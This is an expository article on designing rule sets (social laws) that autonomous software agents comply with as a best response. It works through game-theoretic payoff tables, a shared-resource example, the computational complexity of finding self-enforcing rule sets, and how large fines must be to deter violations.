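# Designing rule sets that autonomous agents comply with as a best response

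## Rule sets, autonomous agents and best responses

A rule set for a multi-agent system lists the actions each agent must not take and the states of the system in which it must not take them. The agents are programs or robots that choose their own actions to pursue their own goals, so they might not follow the rules. One solution, which researchers borrowed from game theory, is to write the rules so that each agent best serves its own goals by complying when the others comply. Much of the literature calls rule sets "normative systems" or "social laws".

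### Two agents and one resource

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) uses a small example in which two software agents share a resource, such as a printer, that only one of them can hold at a time. The system has two states, one in which agent 1 holds the resource and one in which agent 2 does. The holder can either keep the resource or give it away. Each agent wants to have it as often and for as long as possible.

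Without rules, whichever agent starts with the resource can keep it forever. Suppose the designer, who is the person, company or standards body responsible for the whole system, wants both agents to get the resource again and again. The property that the designer wants the system to have is called the objective. The designer could forbid agent 1, agent 2 or both from keeping the resource. If the rule binds only one agent, the other can still keep the resource indefinitely. Binding both secures the objective, because the holder must then hand the resource over at every step.

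It secures the objective, that is, if both agents obey.

### Social laws and the assumption of obedience

The early work on rule sets assumed that agents would obey them. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a preliminary account of what they called social laws in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and developed it in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They found the idea implicit in much of artificial intelligence and credited Yoram Moses and Tennenholtz with making it explicit.

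A motivating case for social laws was a plan at Stanford to fill a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A central programmer could not foresee every interaction among the robots and would have to reprogram all of them whenever one joined or left. If the robots instead negotiated each encounter as it arose, they might end up negotiating at every step. A social law is a compromise between these two approaches. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a traffic controller.

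A law that restricts what agents may do makes each agent's neighbours more predictable, but the loss of freedom can outweigh that benefit. In one of the traffic laws that Shoham and Tennenholtz analyse, every robot on a square grid must keep moving along a single snaking circuit. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel the entire grid to reach a nearby point. A more elaborate law lays one-way lanes over the grid and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first. Robots can then take close to the shortest route, provided they can sense their immediate neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid.

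Both guarantees depend on every programmer abiding by the law. In their conclusion, Shoham and Tennenholtz list "law-abiding citizenship" among the assumptions that would be harder to relax, and ask how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents.

Assuming that agents will obey a traffic law causes few problems for a firm that owns every robot in its warehouse, because the firm writes the law into the code and tests it. When different parties build the agents, each programmer answers to a different employer or client and can leave the law out if doing so helps. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) raised this objection in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. Under the social-law approach, they wrote, agents follow the laws "simply because they were designed to, and not because they individually benefit". Obeying may therefore not be "stable", since an agent that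 expects everyone else to obey might do better by breaking the law. They wanted rules that would give no company, having seen them, a reason to rebuild its agents with a different and more manipulative strategy.

In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) granted that "some laws might be considered irrational" once each agent has a different designer, and that the theory had neglected stability. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) still describe unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field, and relaxing it as an urgent problem.

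### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

The two agents with one resource show exactly where obedience breaks down. Take the rule set that forbids both of them to keep the resource, and let each agent decide whether to comply. Ågotnes and colleagues work out what each agent gets in the four possible cases:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 ignores the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
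| **Agent 1 ignores the rules** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by how well they serve an agent's goals. Here it counts how many places the agent moves up its own list of goals, compared with a system that has no rules. Only the order of each agent's payoffs matters, and payoffs can't be compared between agents.

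An agent's best response is a choice that does at least as well as any other available to it, given what the other agents do. If agent 2 complies with the rules, agent 1 gets 2 by complying and 3 by ignoring them, because it keeps receiving the resource and is free to hold on to it. Agent 1's best response is therefore to ignore the rules. If agent 2 ignores the rules, agent 1 gets 0 either way, so both choices are best responses.

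A dominant strategy is a best response whatever the others do. Ignoring the rules is weakly dominant for both agents, because it ties with complying in one of the two cases and does better in the other.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its choice alone. Three of the four cells in the table are Nash equilibria: the cell where both agents ignore the rules, and the two where only one agent complies, since that agent gets 0 and would still get 0 if it stopped. The cell where both comply, which is the outcome the designer wanted, is not an equilibrium, even though both agents are better off there than with no rules.

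A similar problem arises on the internet. The textbook *Essentials of Game Theory* (2008) illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two users whose traffic runs under TCP, a protocol that makes senders slow down when the network is congested. Each user can run a correct version or a defective one that never slows down. If both run the correct version, each has a payoff of −1. If only one does, that user gets −4 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets −3. The defective version is strictly better whatever the other user does (0 against −1, and −3 against −4), so in the only equilibrium both users run it, and both are worse off than if they had followed the protocol.

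A rule set is self-enforcing if everyone complying is a Nash equilibrium. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a contract self-enforcing in the same sense, meaning that no party can do better by breaking it while the others keep it. This condition covers only one agent deviating alone, so it does not rule out two agents gaining by deviating together. It also leaves open what an agent should do when it expects the others to disobey.

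Which action is "better" also depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. Economists usually assume that agents maximise their expected payoff, whereas Tennenholtz studied agents that maximise their worst possible payoff. The latter goal suits a contractor who has promised a client a specific result and cannot risk falling short.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that a player fixes before the game starts. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that this is an imperfect model of people but a good model of software programmed in advance. When such software "chooses" whether to comply with a rule, the choice is really the programmer's.

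### Building obedience in, preventing violations, making compliance pay

A designer who controls the agents' code can program them to obey, as the early work on social laws assumed. A designer who controls only the environment can sometimes make the forbidden action impossible, which is usually called regimentation. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot and contrasts it with regulation, under which agents could violate a rule but choose not to. In the resource example, a scheduler that took the resource away from its holder after every turn would regiment the rule, and the agents' preferences would then not affect the outcome.

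Regimentation works only within the systems that the designer controls. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank's software can guarantee that no account is overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a library that requires readers to return books within two weeks but cannot make late returns impossible.

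Regimentation has drawbacks even where it is available. Grossi and colleagues report the common view that it makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, and they add that policy makers have limited foresight too. If a rule is a mistake, nobody in a regimented system can depart from it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, where they argue that a designer can write constraints that cover every situation exactly only in a small, controlled environment.

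The remaining option is to leave violations possible but make compliance a best response. A rule designer could choose different restrictions, attach a sanction to violations, or rely on the agents meeting again. In the TCP case, a fine of 2, imposed with certainty on anyone running the defective version, would make the correct version the better choice whatever the other user did. This approach doesn't require the rule designer to know how an agent works inside. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe their rules as a specification of the encounter, not of the agent: each agent's designer builds whatever it likes, and a rational one will build an agent that behaves as intended. Incentives are therefore the natural tool when agents come from many different builders, provided that the agents respond to them.

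### Why agents fail to comply

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) lists three possible causes of non-compliance. It may be accidental, as when a message fails to arrive and some agents never learn the rules. It may be deliberate but rational, because the agent does not see compliance as being in its own interest. Or it may be deliberately irrational, as in the paper's example of a computer virus.

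Incentives work on a rational violator, but they have no effect on an agent that doesn't know the rule, and they can backfire with a hostile agent that wants to be sanctioned. As an example of such trolling, Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless car that always breaks the speed limit because its owner wants to show the world that the fines do not matter.

The boundary between self-interest and irrationality is less firm than the three causes suggest, because it depends on what the designer knows about the agent's goals. The speeding car looks irrational to a designer who assumes that owners dislike fines, until the designer learns what this owner wants. Self-interest also doesn't have to mean selfishness. Slavkovik and colleagues also describe a robot guide dog that deliberately disobeys the command to go forward because a car is running the red light, and its user shares the goal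 it is pursuing. For a designer, the important distinction is whether an agent acts on the incentives the rules create. A faulty agent is one that does not, whether because of error, breakdown, malice or goals that nobody else knows about.

### Open systems

Faulty agents and goals the designer does not know are hardest to exclude from an open system, which agents built by different parties can enter and leave. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, give three marks of openness: the members' internal workings are not public, the members may not share a measure of success, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Many other writers add that members come and go at will, which Artikis and Pitt treat as a separate matter.

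Self-enforcing rules are especially attractive to a designer who cannot build obedience into the agents and may have trouble even estimating the payoffs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein observe that if following the rules benefits each member and not just the group, good behaviour can survive a constant turnover of members.

Recent work on AI agents describes the same situation in terms of principals, the people or organisations for whom agents act. According to *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a coordination protocol, a system has multiple principals when at least two independent parties each have an agent in it and neither has authority over the other's. When two such agents disagree, nobody can decide for both. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) finds this pattern in ordinary buildings, where parties with partly conflicting interests increasingly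 act through artificial agents. Like Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, it recommends designing the rules of the encounter because nobody can count on goodwill.

Most commercial agents do not yet operate under such conditions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept a common framework, and open environments with no central authority. Their consultations with a selection of firms suggested that in mid-2026 most agents either worked on internal tasks or dealt with customers under tight restrictions, and that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. Developers can still build obedience into many of these systems, to the extent that they can make it reliable. But consumers' own agents had begun to use companies'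 services, and the companies cannot program those agents.

Ågotnes and colleagues call it "highly attractive" to make compliance the rational choice where possible, but name two limits. The first is that an incentive-compatible rule set, meaning one that each agent has an interest in following, may not exist for the designer's objective. The example of two agents with one resource illustrates this. The only rule set that guarantees the resource keeps returning to both agents forbids both from keeping it, and each agent does better by breaking it when the other complies. Restrictions alone therefore cannot solve the designer's problem in this example. Adding penalties might, but the second limit is that in large, internet-like systems violations can be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose, for instance across national borders.

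They also identified a limit that applies even when a suitable rule set exists. Some agents in large open systems are still likely to behave irrationally, and an equilibrium guarantees nothing about agents that do not act on their incentives. They therefore asked how many agents can ignore a rule set before its objective fails.

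## When complying with a rule set is a best response

Whether an agent does best by complying depends on what it wants and on what the rules leave possible. *Normative System Games* models both, and its model produces the payoffs of 2, 3 and 0 for the two agents with one resource. The designer in that example can choose from eight rule sets, only one of which forbids both agents to keep the resource. Applying the model to all eight shows what we can and cannot conclude from a rule set being self-enforcing.

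### A graph whose arrows belong to agents

The model represents a system as a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is a possible single step from one state to another, and it belongs to the agent whose action causes that step. Agents act one at a time, a simplification that Ågotnes and colleagues consider convenient but not essential. The designer lists the states in which the system might start.

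The resource example has two states and four arrows. In each state, keeping the resource is an arrow back to the same state, and giving it away is an arrow to the other state. The system might start in either state, because nobody knows in advance who will have the resource first.

A rule set is a list of arrows that the agents must not use. If everyone complies, the system behaves as if those arrows had been deleted from the graph. The only condition is that every state keeps at least one outgoing arrow, since otherwise the system could reach a state where every action breaks the rules. Of the 16 ways to delete some, all or none of the four arrows, nine meet this condition, because in each state the rules can forbid keeping, forbid giving or forbid neither.

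If only some agents comply, only the arrows forbidden to those agents disappear. Suppose the rules forbid both agents to keep the resource, but only agent 1 complies. The system then behaves as it would under a rule set that restricted agent 1 alone. The designer can therefore use the same method to work out the effects of obedience and disobedience, changing only which arrows to delete.

### Ranked goals

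Each agent has a list of goals in order of priority. Ågotnes and colleagues write the goals in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for describing what can happen and what must happen in a graph like this one. A path is an endless sequence of states that follows the arrows. A CTL formula can describe every path (written A) or at least one path (E), and what is true at every moment on it (□) or at some moment (♦). If p stands for "this agent holds the resource", each agent's list looks like this, with the most desired goal at the top:

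| Goal | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | A□p | Whatever happens, the agent always has the resource. |
| 7 | A♦E□p | Whatever happens, a moment comes from which the agent could have the resource for ever. |
| 6 | A□A♦p | Whatever happens, the agent gets the resource again and again. |
| 5 | E♦A□p | A moment might come from which the agent is certain to have the resource for ever. |
| 4 | A□E♦p | Whatever happens, the agent still has a chance of having the resource, now or later. |
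| 3 | E♦E□p | A moment might come from which the agent could have the resource for ever. |
| 2 | E□E♦p | Events might unfold so that the agent never loses its chance of having the resource. |
| 1 | E♦p | The agent might have the resource at some point. |
| 0 | true | No requirement. |

An agent's utility is the number of the highest goal that holds from every possible starting state. Once an agent has secured a goal, it doesn't care about the ones further down. Writing K for the graph, the utility of agent i is

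u_i(K) = the largest j such that goal j on agent i's list holds in K.

Without rules, each agent's utility is 4. Whoever holds the resource might give it away, so the other agent always has a chance of getting it. Goal 5 fails because the agent itself might give the resource away at any time. Goals 6 and 7 fail because the other agent might keep the resource forever, and goal 8 fails because the other agent might have it at the start.

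The wording of goal 7 comes from the lecture slides *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012). The formula printed in the 2007 paper requires that, at every moment, the agent could have the resource from then on. An agent can only meet that requirement if it always holds the resource, so the printed goal 7 is the same as goal 8. Under the printed formula, neither agent would gain by cheating in the example. The formula on the slides gives the payoffs that the paper reports.

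### Better off with the rules, or better off obeying them

Before the system starts, each agent chooses whether to comply with the rule set η or ignore it. Ågotnes and colleagues offer two tests of how the agents evaluate the rules. K†η is the graph with the forbidden arrows removed.

A rule set is individually rational if every agent is better off when everyone complies than it would be with no rules at all:

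u_i(K†η) > u_i(K) for every agent i.

The other test is whether the rule set is self-enforcing. Let η−i be the rule set without the restrictions on agent i. The condition is

u_i(K†η) ≥ u_i(K†(η−i)) for every agent i.

The two conditions compare the same outcome with different alternatives. The first compares it with a system without rules, and the second with one in which only agent i is free to disobey while the others keep obeying. An agent may therefore want to break rules it is glad to have, as people do with speed limits. An agent that wishes the rules had never existed may still have no reason to break them, because its own disobedience wouldn't release anyone else from them.

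The equilibrium condition that Ågotnes and colleagues define does not support their claim that individual rationality is necessary, though not sufficient, for expecting everyone to respect a rule set. The condition does not refer to the system without rules, and in the resource example no rule set satisfies both it and individual rationality.

### All nine rule sets for the shared resource

The table gives each agent's utility under the nine rule sets if both comply, and then its utility if it alone ignored its restrictions. A dash means the rules don't restrict that agent. The utilities come from Ågotnes's slides, which have a 7 in two places where the 2007 paper has an 8. An 8 is impossible here, since either agent might start without the resource.

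| What the rules forbid | Both comply (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1 alone ignores them | Agent 2 alone ignores them | Self-enforcing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4, 4 | – | – | (no rules) |
| Agent 1 keeping | 4, 7 | 4 | – | Yes |
| Agent 2 keeping | 7, 4 | – | 4 | Yes |
| Both keeping | 6, 6 | 7 | 7 | No |
| Agent 1 giving | 5, 0 | 4 | – | Yes |
| Agent 2 giving | 0, 5 | – | 4 | Yes |
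| Agent 1 keeping, agent 2 giving | 0, 7 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| Agent 1 giving, agent 2 keeping | 7, 0 | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Both giving | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Seven of the eight rule sets that forbid something are self-enforcing. The exception forbids both agents to keep the resource. It is also the only one that leaves both agents better off than having no rules, and the only one that secures the designer's objective. Under this rule set, an agent gets 6 if both comply and 7 if it alone cheats. These are the earlier payoffs of 2 and 3 plus the 4 it gets without rules.

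At the other extreme, the last rule set forbids both agents from giving the resource away, so whoever has it first keeps it forever. Since neither agent can count on being first, neither is guaranteed ever to have the resource, and both agents' payoffs fall from 4 to 0. The rule set is still self-enforcing, because an agent that ignored it would gain only the freedom to give the resource away, which doesn't help it get the resource from the other agent.

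A self-enforcing rule set can be bad for everyone, and it can be very unfair. If the rules forbid agent 1 from keeping the resource and forbid agent 2 from giving it away, agent 2 keeps the resource permanently and agent 1 ends up with nothing, yet neither gains by disobeying.

Requiring efficiency as well does not help much. Ågotnes and colleagues call a rule set Pareto efficient if no other rule set would make every agent better off. Five of the nine rule sets meet this definition, and two of those five leave one agent with 0. The usual definition is stricter, requiring that no other rule set make one agent better off without making another worse off. It excludes the two most lopsided rule sets, because letting agent 2 give the resource away again would raise agent 1 from 0 to 4 and leave agent 2 at 7.

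Five of the seven successful rule sets meet the equilibrium condition only because it uses "≥" instead of ">". In these five, each agent that the rules restrict gets the same payoff whether it complies or not. Ågotnes and colleagues write that in a self-enforcing system "there is a positive incentive for all to comply", but the condition only requires that no agent gains by disobeying. An agent that gains nothing by complying has a weak reason to do so. Somebody has to write and test the code that makes it follow a rule, and if that work lowered its payoff even slightly, disobeying would be the better choice. For example, under the rule set that only forbids agent 1 to keep the resource, agent 1 gets 4 whatever it does, but its choice determines whether agent 2 gets 7 or 4.

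If a designer required every restricted agent to do strictly better by complying, only two rule sets would remain, one forbidding agent 1 from giving the resource away and the other forbidding agent 2 from doing so. Each raises the restricted agent's payoff from 4 to 5 and lowers the other agent's to 0, so neither helps a designer who wants the agents to share.

### Goals that restrictions can and cannot damage

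An agent can partly predict how a rule set will affect it from the form of its goals alone. A rule set deletes arrows from a graph, which can remove paths but never add any. A goal is universal, in the terminology of Ågotnes and colleagues, if it describes every path, as in "whatever happens, no collision ever occurs". Such a goal stays true under any additional restriction. An existential goal requires only that some suitable path exist, as in "it is possible to reach the charger within ten moves", so a restriction can make it false by deleting the only such path.

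An agent whose highest satisfied goal is universal is never worse off when the designer adds restrictions, because that goal remains true and a higher one might become true. Removing the rules never hurts an agent whose highest satisfied goal under them is existential. Ågotnes and colleagues write that an agent with only existential goals "might well fear any norm".

Shoham and Tennenholtz's snaking circuit illustrates both. It satisfies a robot whose only goal is to avoid collisions, but it stops a robot that needs to reach nearby points quickly from doing so.

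Many goals mix the two forms. Goal 4 in the resource example begins with "whatever happens" but then refers to a chance. Rules can remove that chance, which is how both agents can fall from 4 to 0.

Ågotnes and colleagues state these results for rule sets that everyone obeys, but they also bear on each agent's choice to comply. An agent that complies adds its own restrictions to those the others already observe. If all its goals are universal, the added restrictions can't hurt it, so complying is a best response whatever the rules are and whatever the others do. If every agent has only universal goals, every rule set is therefore self-enforcing. If all of an agent's goals are existential, complying can do no better for it than ignoring the rules. A designer who knows only that the agents want to prevent bad outcomes can therefore expect less resistance than one whose agents want certain outcomes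 to remain possible.

### Why finding a self-enforcing rule set is hard

Checking whether a given rule set is self-enforcing is easy in this model. For each agent, a program evaluates that agent's goals on two graphs, one with all the forbidden arrows removed and one with only the other agents' removed, and compares the results. With two agents and eight goals each, this takes at most 32 evaluations. Programs called model checkers can evaluate a CTL goal in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph and the goal.

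Finding a self-enforcing rule set is harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states. If every state in the graph has two outgoing arrows, there are three options per state. Two states therefore give nine rule sets, as in the example, and 20 states give about 3.5 billion. The designer would like a method that doesn't require checking them all.

Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, even with two agents. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a program can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the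 blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is simple, but nobody knows an algorithm much faster than trying all possible groups.

The proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, called SAT, into the search for a rule set. SAT asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The translation works roughly as follows:

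1. For a formula with three variables, build a graph in which agent 1 chooses among six arrows, a "true" arrow and a "false" arrow for each variable. Agent 2 then chooses among six arrows of the same kind.
2. A rule set that forbids one arrow of each pair now represents an assignment, because the arrow that remains gives the value of the variable.
3. Give both agents the same top goal: that the arrows left to agent 1 and those left to agent 2 represent the same assignment, and that this assignment makes the formula true.
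4. Give each agent a lower goal of having all six of its own arrows available.

If some assignment makes the formula true, the designer can forbid the arrows that don't belong to it. Both agents then achieve their top goal, and either would lose it by breaking the rules, so the rule set is self-enforcing. If no assignment works, the top goal cannot be achieved. Any rule set must then forbid at least one arrow to at least one agent, and that agent regains its lower goal by ignoring the rules. A self-enforcing rule set therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and a fast way to find one would also solve SAT quickly.

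Most designers want more than a self-enforcing rule set, since such a rule set may be worthless. According to Ågotnes's slides, deciding whether a self-enforcing rule set exists that secures a particular objective is NP-complete. Deciding whether an individually rational rule set exists is NP-complete even for a single agent. Even checking whether a given rule set is Pareto efficient is hard, because the designer has to rule out every alternative that would be better for everyone.

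Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a more specific reason for pessimism. The hypothesis is that any method for solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Because the translation uses only about four states per variable, the hypothesis implied that finding a self-enforcing rule set would, in the worst case, take time exponential in the number of states. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, as Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation removes that argument, but P versus NP is still open and the problem is still NP-complete. It also has no practical effect for now, because OpenAI's algorithm still searches exhaustively on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

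NP-completeness concerns the worst case, which a designer may never encounter. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, existing solvers could work well on the problems people care about. Wu and colleagues study a version of the problem that is at least as hard, and they translate it into integer linear programming, a standard form of optimisation problem for which industry has mature software.

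Checking is easy relative to the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous. If a hundred agents each choose between two actions simultaneously, the graph must represent 2^100 combinations. Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Big, but not unruly*, avoid this growth for systems where only the number of agents taking each action matters, not which agents take it. A hundred agents with two actions then produce 101 cases. If the number of actions is fixed, the time needed to check what happens when a given group complies grows only polynomially with the number of agents, even if the rules forbid different actions to different agents.

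A more expressive language for goals can make checking difficult again. In the language CTL*, evaluating even one goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports that results in the wider literature on rule design range from NP-complete to beyond exponential time, depending on how researchers describe the system and the rules.

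### What the model assumes

In the model, an agent either obeys all of its restrictions forever or obeys none of them. A real agent might prefer following two rules to following neither, but like it best to follow only the first. The model would count complying as a best response because it leaves out this better option. A real agent could also obey only some of the time, for example by keeping the resource for nine turns and handing it over on the tenth. The other agent would still get the resource repeatedly, so the designer's objective would still be met. Agents in the model also choose only once, so none of them can respond to what the others have done.

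The results also depend on the agents choosing before they know who will have the resource first. If they knew it would be agent 1, all three rule sets that forbid agent 1 to keep the resource would fail the equilibrium test, not just the one that restricts both agents. For instance, under the rule that forbids only agent 1 to keep it, agent 1 would get 4 by complying and 7 by ignoring the rule, since it could keep the resource. Two of the seven successes therefore depend on the agents' ignorance of the starting state. Assuming this ignorance may be fair if the programmers fix the agents' behaviour in advance, but not if the agents can reconsider once the system is running.

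More oddly, the model treats an agent as if it had no control over its own later choices, because "whatever happens" includes everything the agent itself might do. So forbidding agent 1 to give the resource away raises its utility from 4 to 5, since without the rule it can't be certain that it will keep the resource. An agent that can stick to a plan doesn't need a rule to stop it from doing what it doesn't want to do. Ågotnes and colleagues note that designers could instead express goals in alternating-time temporal logic, which Wu and colleagues use. Its formulas describe what an agent or a group can bring about whatever the others do. If the goals described what agent 1 can ensure for itself, it would already have the power to keep the resource once it got it, and the rule wouldn't raise its utility. The two rule sets that gave an agent a strict reason to comply would then no longer give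 it one.

The designer must also know each agent's goals in some detail, because a small error can change whether compliance is a best response. Suppose both agents ranked goal 6 (getting the resource again and again) above goal 7 (being able to have it for ever at some point), which swaps two neighbouring goals on a list of nine. Under the fair rule set, an agent would achieve goal 6 whether it cheated or complied, and could not achieve goal 8 either way, so it would gain nothing by cheating. The fair rule set, which is the only one that secures the designer's objective, would then be self-enforcing, though only by a tie.

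Wu and colleagues drop part of this assumption. In their version, only the agent itself knows what giving up an action costs it, and the designer knows only how likely different costs are. The designer asks the agents to report their costs, chooses the rule set with the best balance of value and expense, and pays the agents for the actions they give up. For each one, an agent receives the highest cost it could have reported and still been asked to give up the action.

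Suppose the designer would forbid two of an agent's actions if the agent reported a cost of up to 3 per action, and one action if it reported between 3 and 5. An agent whose true cost is 1 receives 3 + 5 = 8 for giving up two actions, a net gain of 6. If it reported 4 instead, it would receive 5 for giving up one action, a net gain of 4, so honest reporting is a best response.

An agent that reports its costs honestly may still break the rules. Wu and colleagues treat voluntary compliance as individual rationality, meaning that no agent expects to end up worse off than it would without the rules. But the agent in the example would do even better by taking the 8 and still using both forbidden actions, because it would avoid its cost of 2. The payments give it a reason to accept the rules and report its costs truthfully, but something else has to make it follow them.

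Finally, utility in the original model is only a ranking. This is enough to decide whether cheating beats complying when the outcome of each is certain, but not when an agent has to weigh probabilities. When the rules forbid both agents to give the resource away, the table shows 0 for each, although one of them will have the resource for ever. An agent with an even chance of being the one that has it might or might not prefer that gamble to having no rules, and a ranking of guaranteed goals isn't enough to determine which. Ågotnes and colleagues mention an alternative in which each goal has a numerical value on a common scale, and say that their results also hold for it. A designer who wanted to use a fine to make agents comply with the fair rule set would need such values, because an agent's loss from the fine has to exceed its gain from moving from goal 6 to goal 7.

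## Fines and rewards that make compliance pay

The fair rule set for the two agents with one resource fails because each agent does better by keeping the resource while the other hands it over. A designer with no better restrictions to choose from can keep the existing ones and change what happens to an agent that breaks them. Grossi and colleagues call the problem of making agents comply with a given set of norms the norm implementation problem. They treat it separately from choosing the norms, so a designer whose fines don't work can replace the fines and keep the rules. They also warn that a rule nobody can implement may do harm by undermining the agents' faith in the other rules.

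### Removing a move or changing what it pays

Their running example is a robot arm that moves blocks. The arm can take the top block off a pile, which the designer allows, or grab a lower block and carry everything above it as well, which the designer forbids. The forbidden move pays the arm more. Grossi and colleagues represent regimentation and punishment as two different changes to this game:

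| | Payoff of the allowed move | Payoff of the forbidden move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original game | 0 | 1 |
| Regimentation | 0 | (move deleted) |
| Perfect enforcement | 1 | 0 |

Perfect enforcement keeps forbidden moves available but changes the payoffs until the best allowed move has a higher payoff than every forbidden one, whereas regimentation removes forbidden moves and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Only the comparison between payoffs matters, so the designer can fine the forbidden move, reward the allowed one, or do both.

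Grossi and colleagues add a method between the two, called retarded preconditions. The system lets the agent act, checks the result, and undoes the action if the result is unacceptable. For example, a database can accept an update and roll it back if it clashes with another. Regimentation is cruder when an action has uncertain effects, because it must block the action itself. The only way to regiment a ban on throwing a six is to forbid throwing the die. But rollback works only when the system can reverse the action, which it cannot do once an agent has read a message.

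Enforcement is perfect when an agent loses its advantage every time it breaks a rule. In practice, someone has to carry out the punishment and may need their own incentive to do it. Even a willing enforcer will miss some violations.

### How large a fine has to be

The standard treatment of uncertain punishment comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. The expected utility of an offence is

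p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into utility.

For an agent that simply maximises its expected payoff, U drops out and the expression becomes Y − pf. Let g be the agent's gain from breaking a rule instead of complying while everyone else complies, and let s be the sanction. Breaking the rule is then worth g − ps more than complying, so complying is a best response when

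p × s ≥ g.

If an agent gains 10 from a violation and the designer detects one violation in five, the fine must be at least 10 / 0.2 = 50. Over five violations, the agent gains 50 and expects to pay the fine once. A fine of exactly 50 leaves the agent indifferent, so a cautious designer would set it slightly higher. The minimum would be 10 if detection were certain and 1,000 if the designer detected one violation in a hundred.

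In the TCP example, a user gains 1 by running the defective version. By the same calculation, a fine of 2 deters defection as long as the network catches at least half of the offenders. If it caught only one in five, the fine would have to be 5.

The condition assumes that an agent keeps its gain even when the designer catches it. If the designer can also take back the gain of 10, a sanction of 40 is enough. The condition also assumes that the designer knows g, which can differ from agent to agent. A sanction of 50 does not deter an agent that gains 30 from the same violation, which would take a sanction of 150. In an open system, the designer has to guess the largest gain it wants to deter.

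Only the product p × s matters to such an agent, so a designer can lower the chance of detection and raise the fine to compensate. This saves money, because detection requires monitoring and investigation, whereas a larger fine costs the designer little. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by catching very few of them and imposing enormous fines. The same holds if they dislike risk, because a rare, huge fine then deters them more than a frequent, small one with the same average. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the fine. Becker noted that judges generally think certainty deters more than severity, and inferred that if they are right, offenders like risk.

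The builder of a software agent sets its attitude to risk, perhaps unintentionally. An agent that maximises its worst possible payoff, the kind Tennenholtz studied, would comply if the sanction were just over 10, however rarely the designer caught violators, because the worst result of a violation would then be a loss. Researchers have since used the deterrence condition to test whether language models respond to expected fines.

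### When no fine is large enough

If the designer never detects a violation, the expected fine p × s is zero however large s is, and an agent with anything to gain will break the rule. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) treats observability as essential to sanctions. A traffic authority, for example, can fine speeding only if it can measure speed. The designer therefore has to improve detection, regiment the rule so that agents cannot break it, or attach the fine to something observable.

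Fines are also limited by what the agent can lose. An agent that owns 30 loses 30 whether the fine is 50 or 5,000, so the designer must raise the detection rate from one in five to at least one in three. Rare, enormous fines therefore work poorly, particularly against programs that hold almost nothing in their own name. A designer can demand a deposit of 50 before letting an agent in, but this excludes agents that can't afford it. The designer can also threaten expulsion, which takes away whatever the agent expected to earn by staying. This threat is weak if the agent was about to leave or can come back under another name.

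A very high fine can also leave an agent with too little to lose to be deterred from the next violation, as Grossi and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent owns 60 and pays a fine of 50. It has 10 left, and a one-in-five chance of losing that is an expected loss of only 2, so the agent profits from any further violation worth more than 2. Becker mentions that judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

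Mistakes are a different problem, because they take away part of the reward for obeying. Let q be the probability that the designer fines an agent that complied. Complying then costs qs on average and the condition becomes

(p − q) × s ≥ g.

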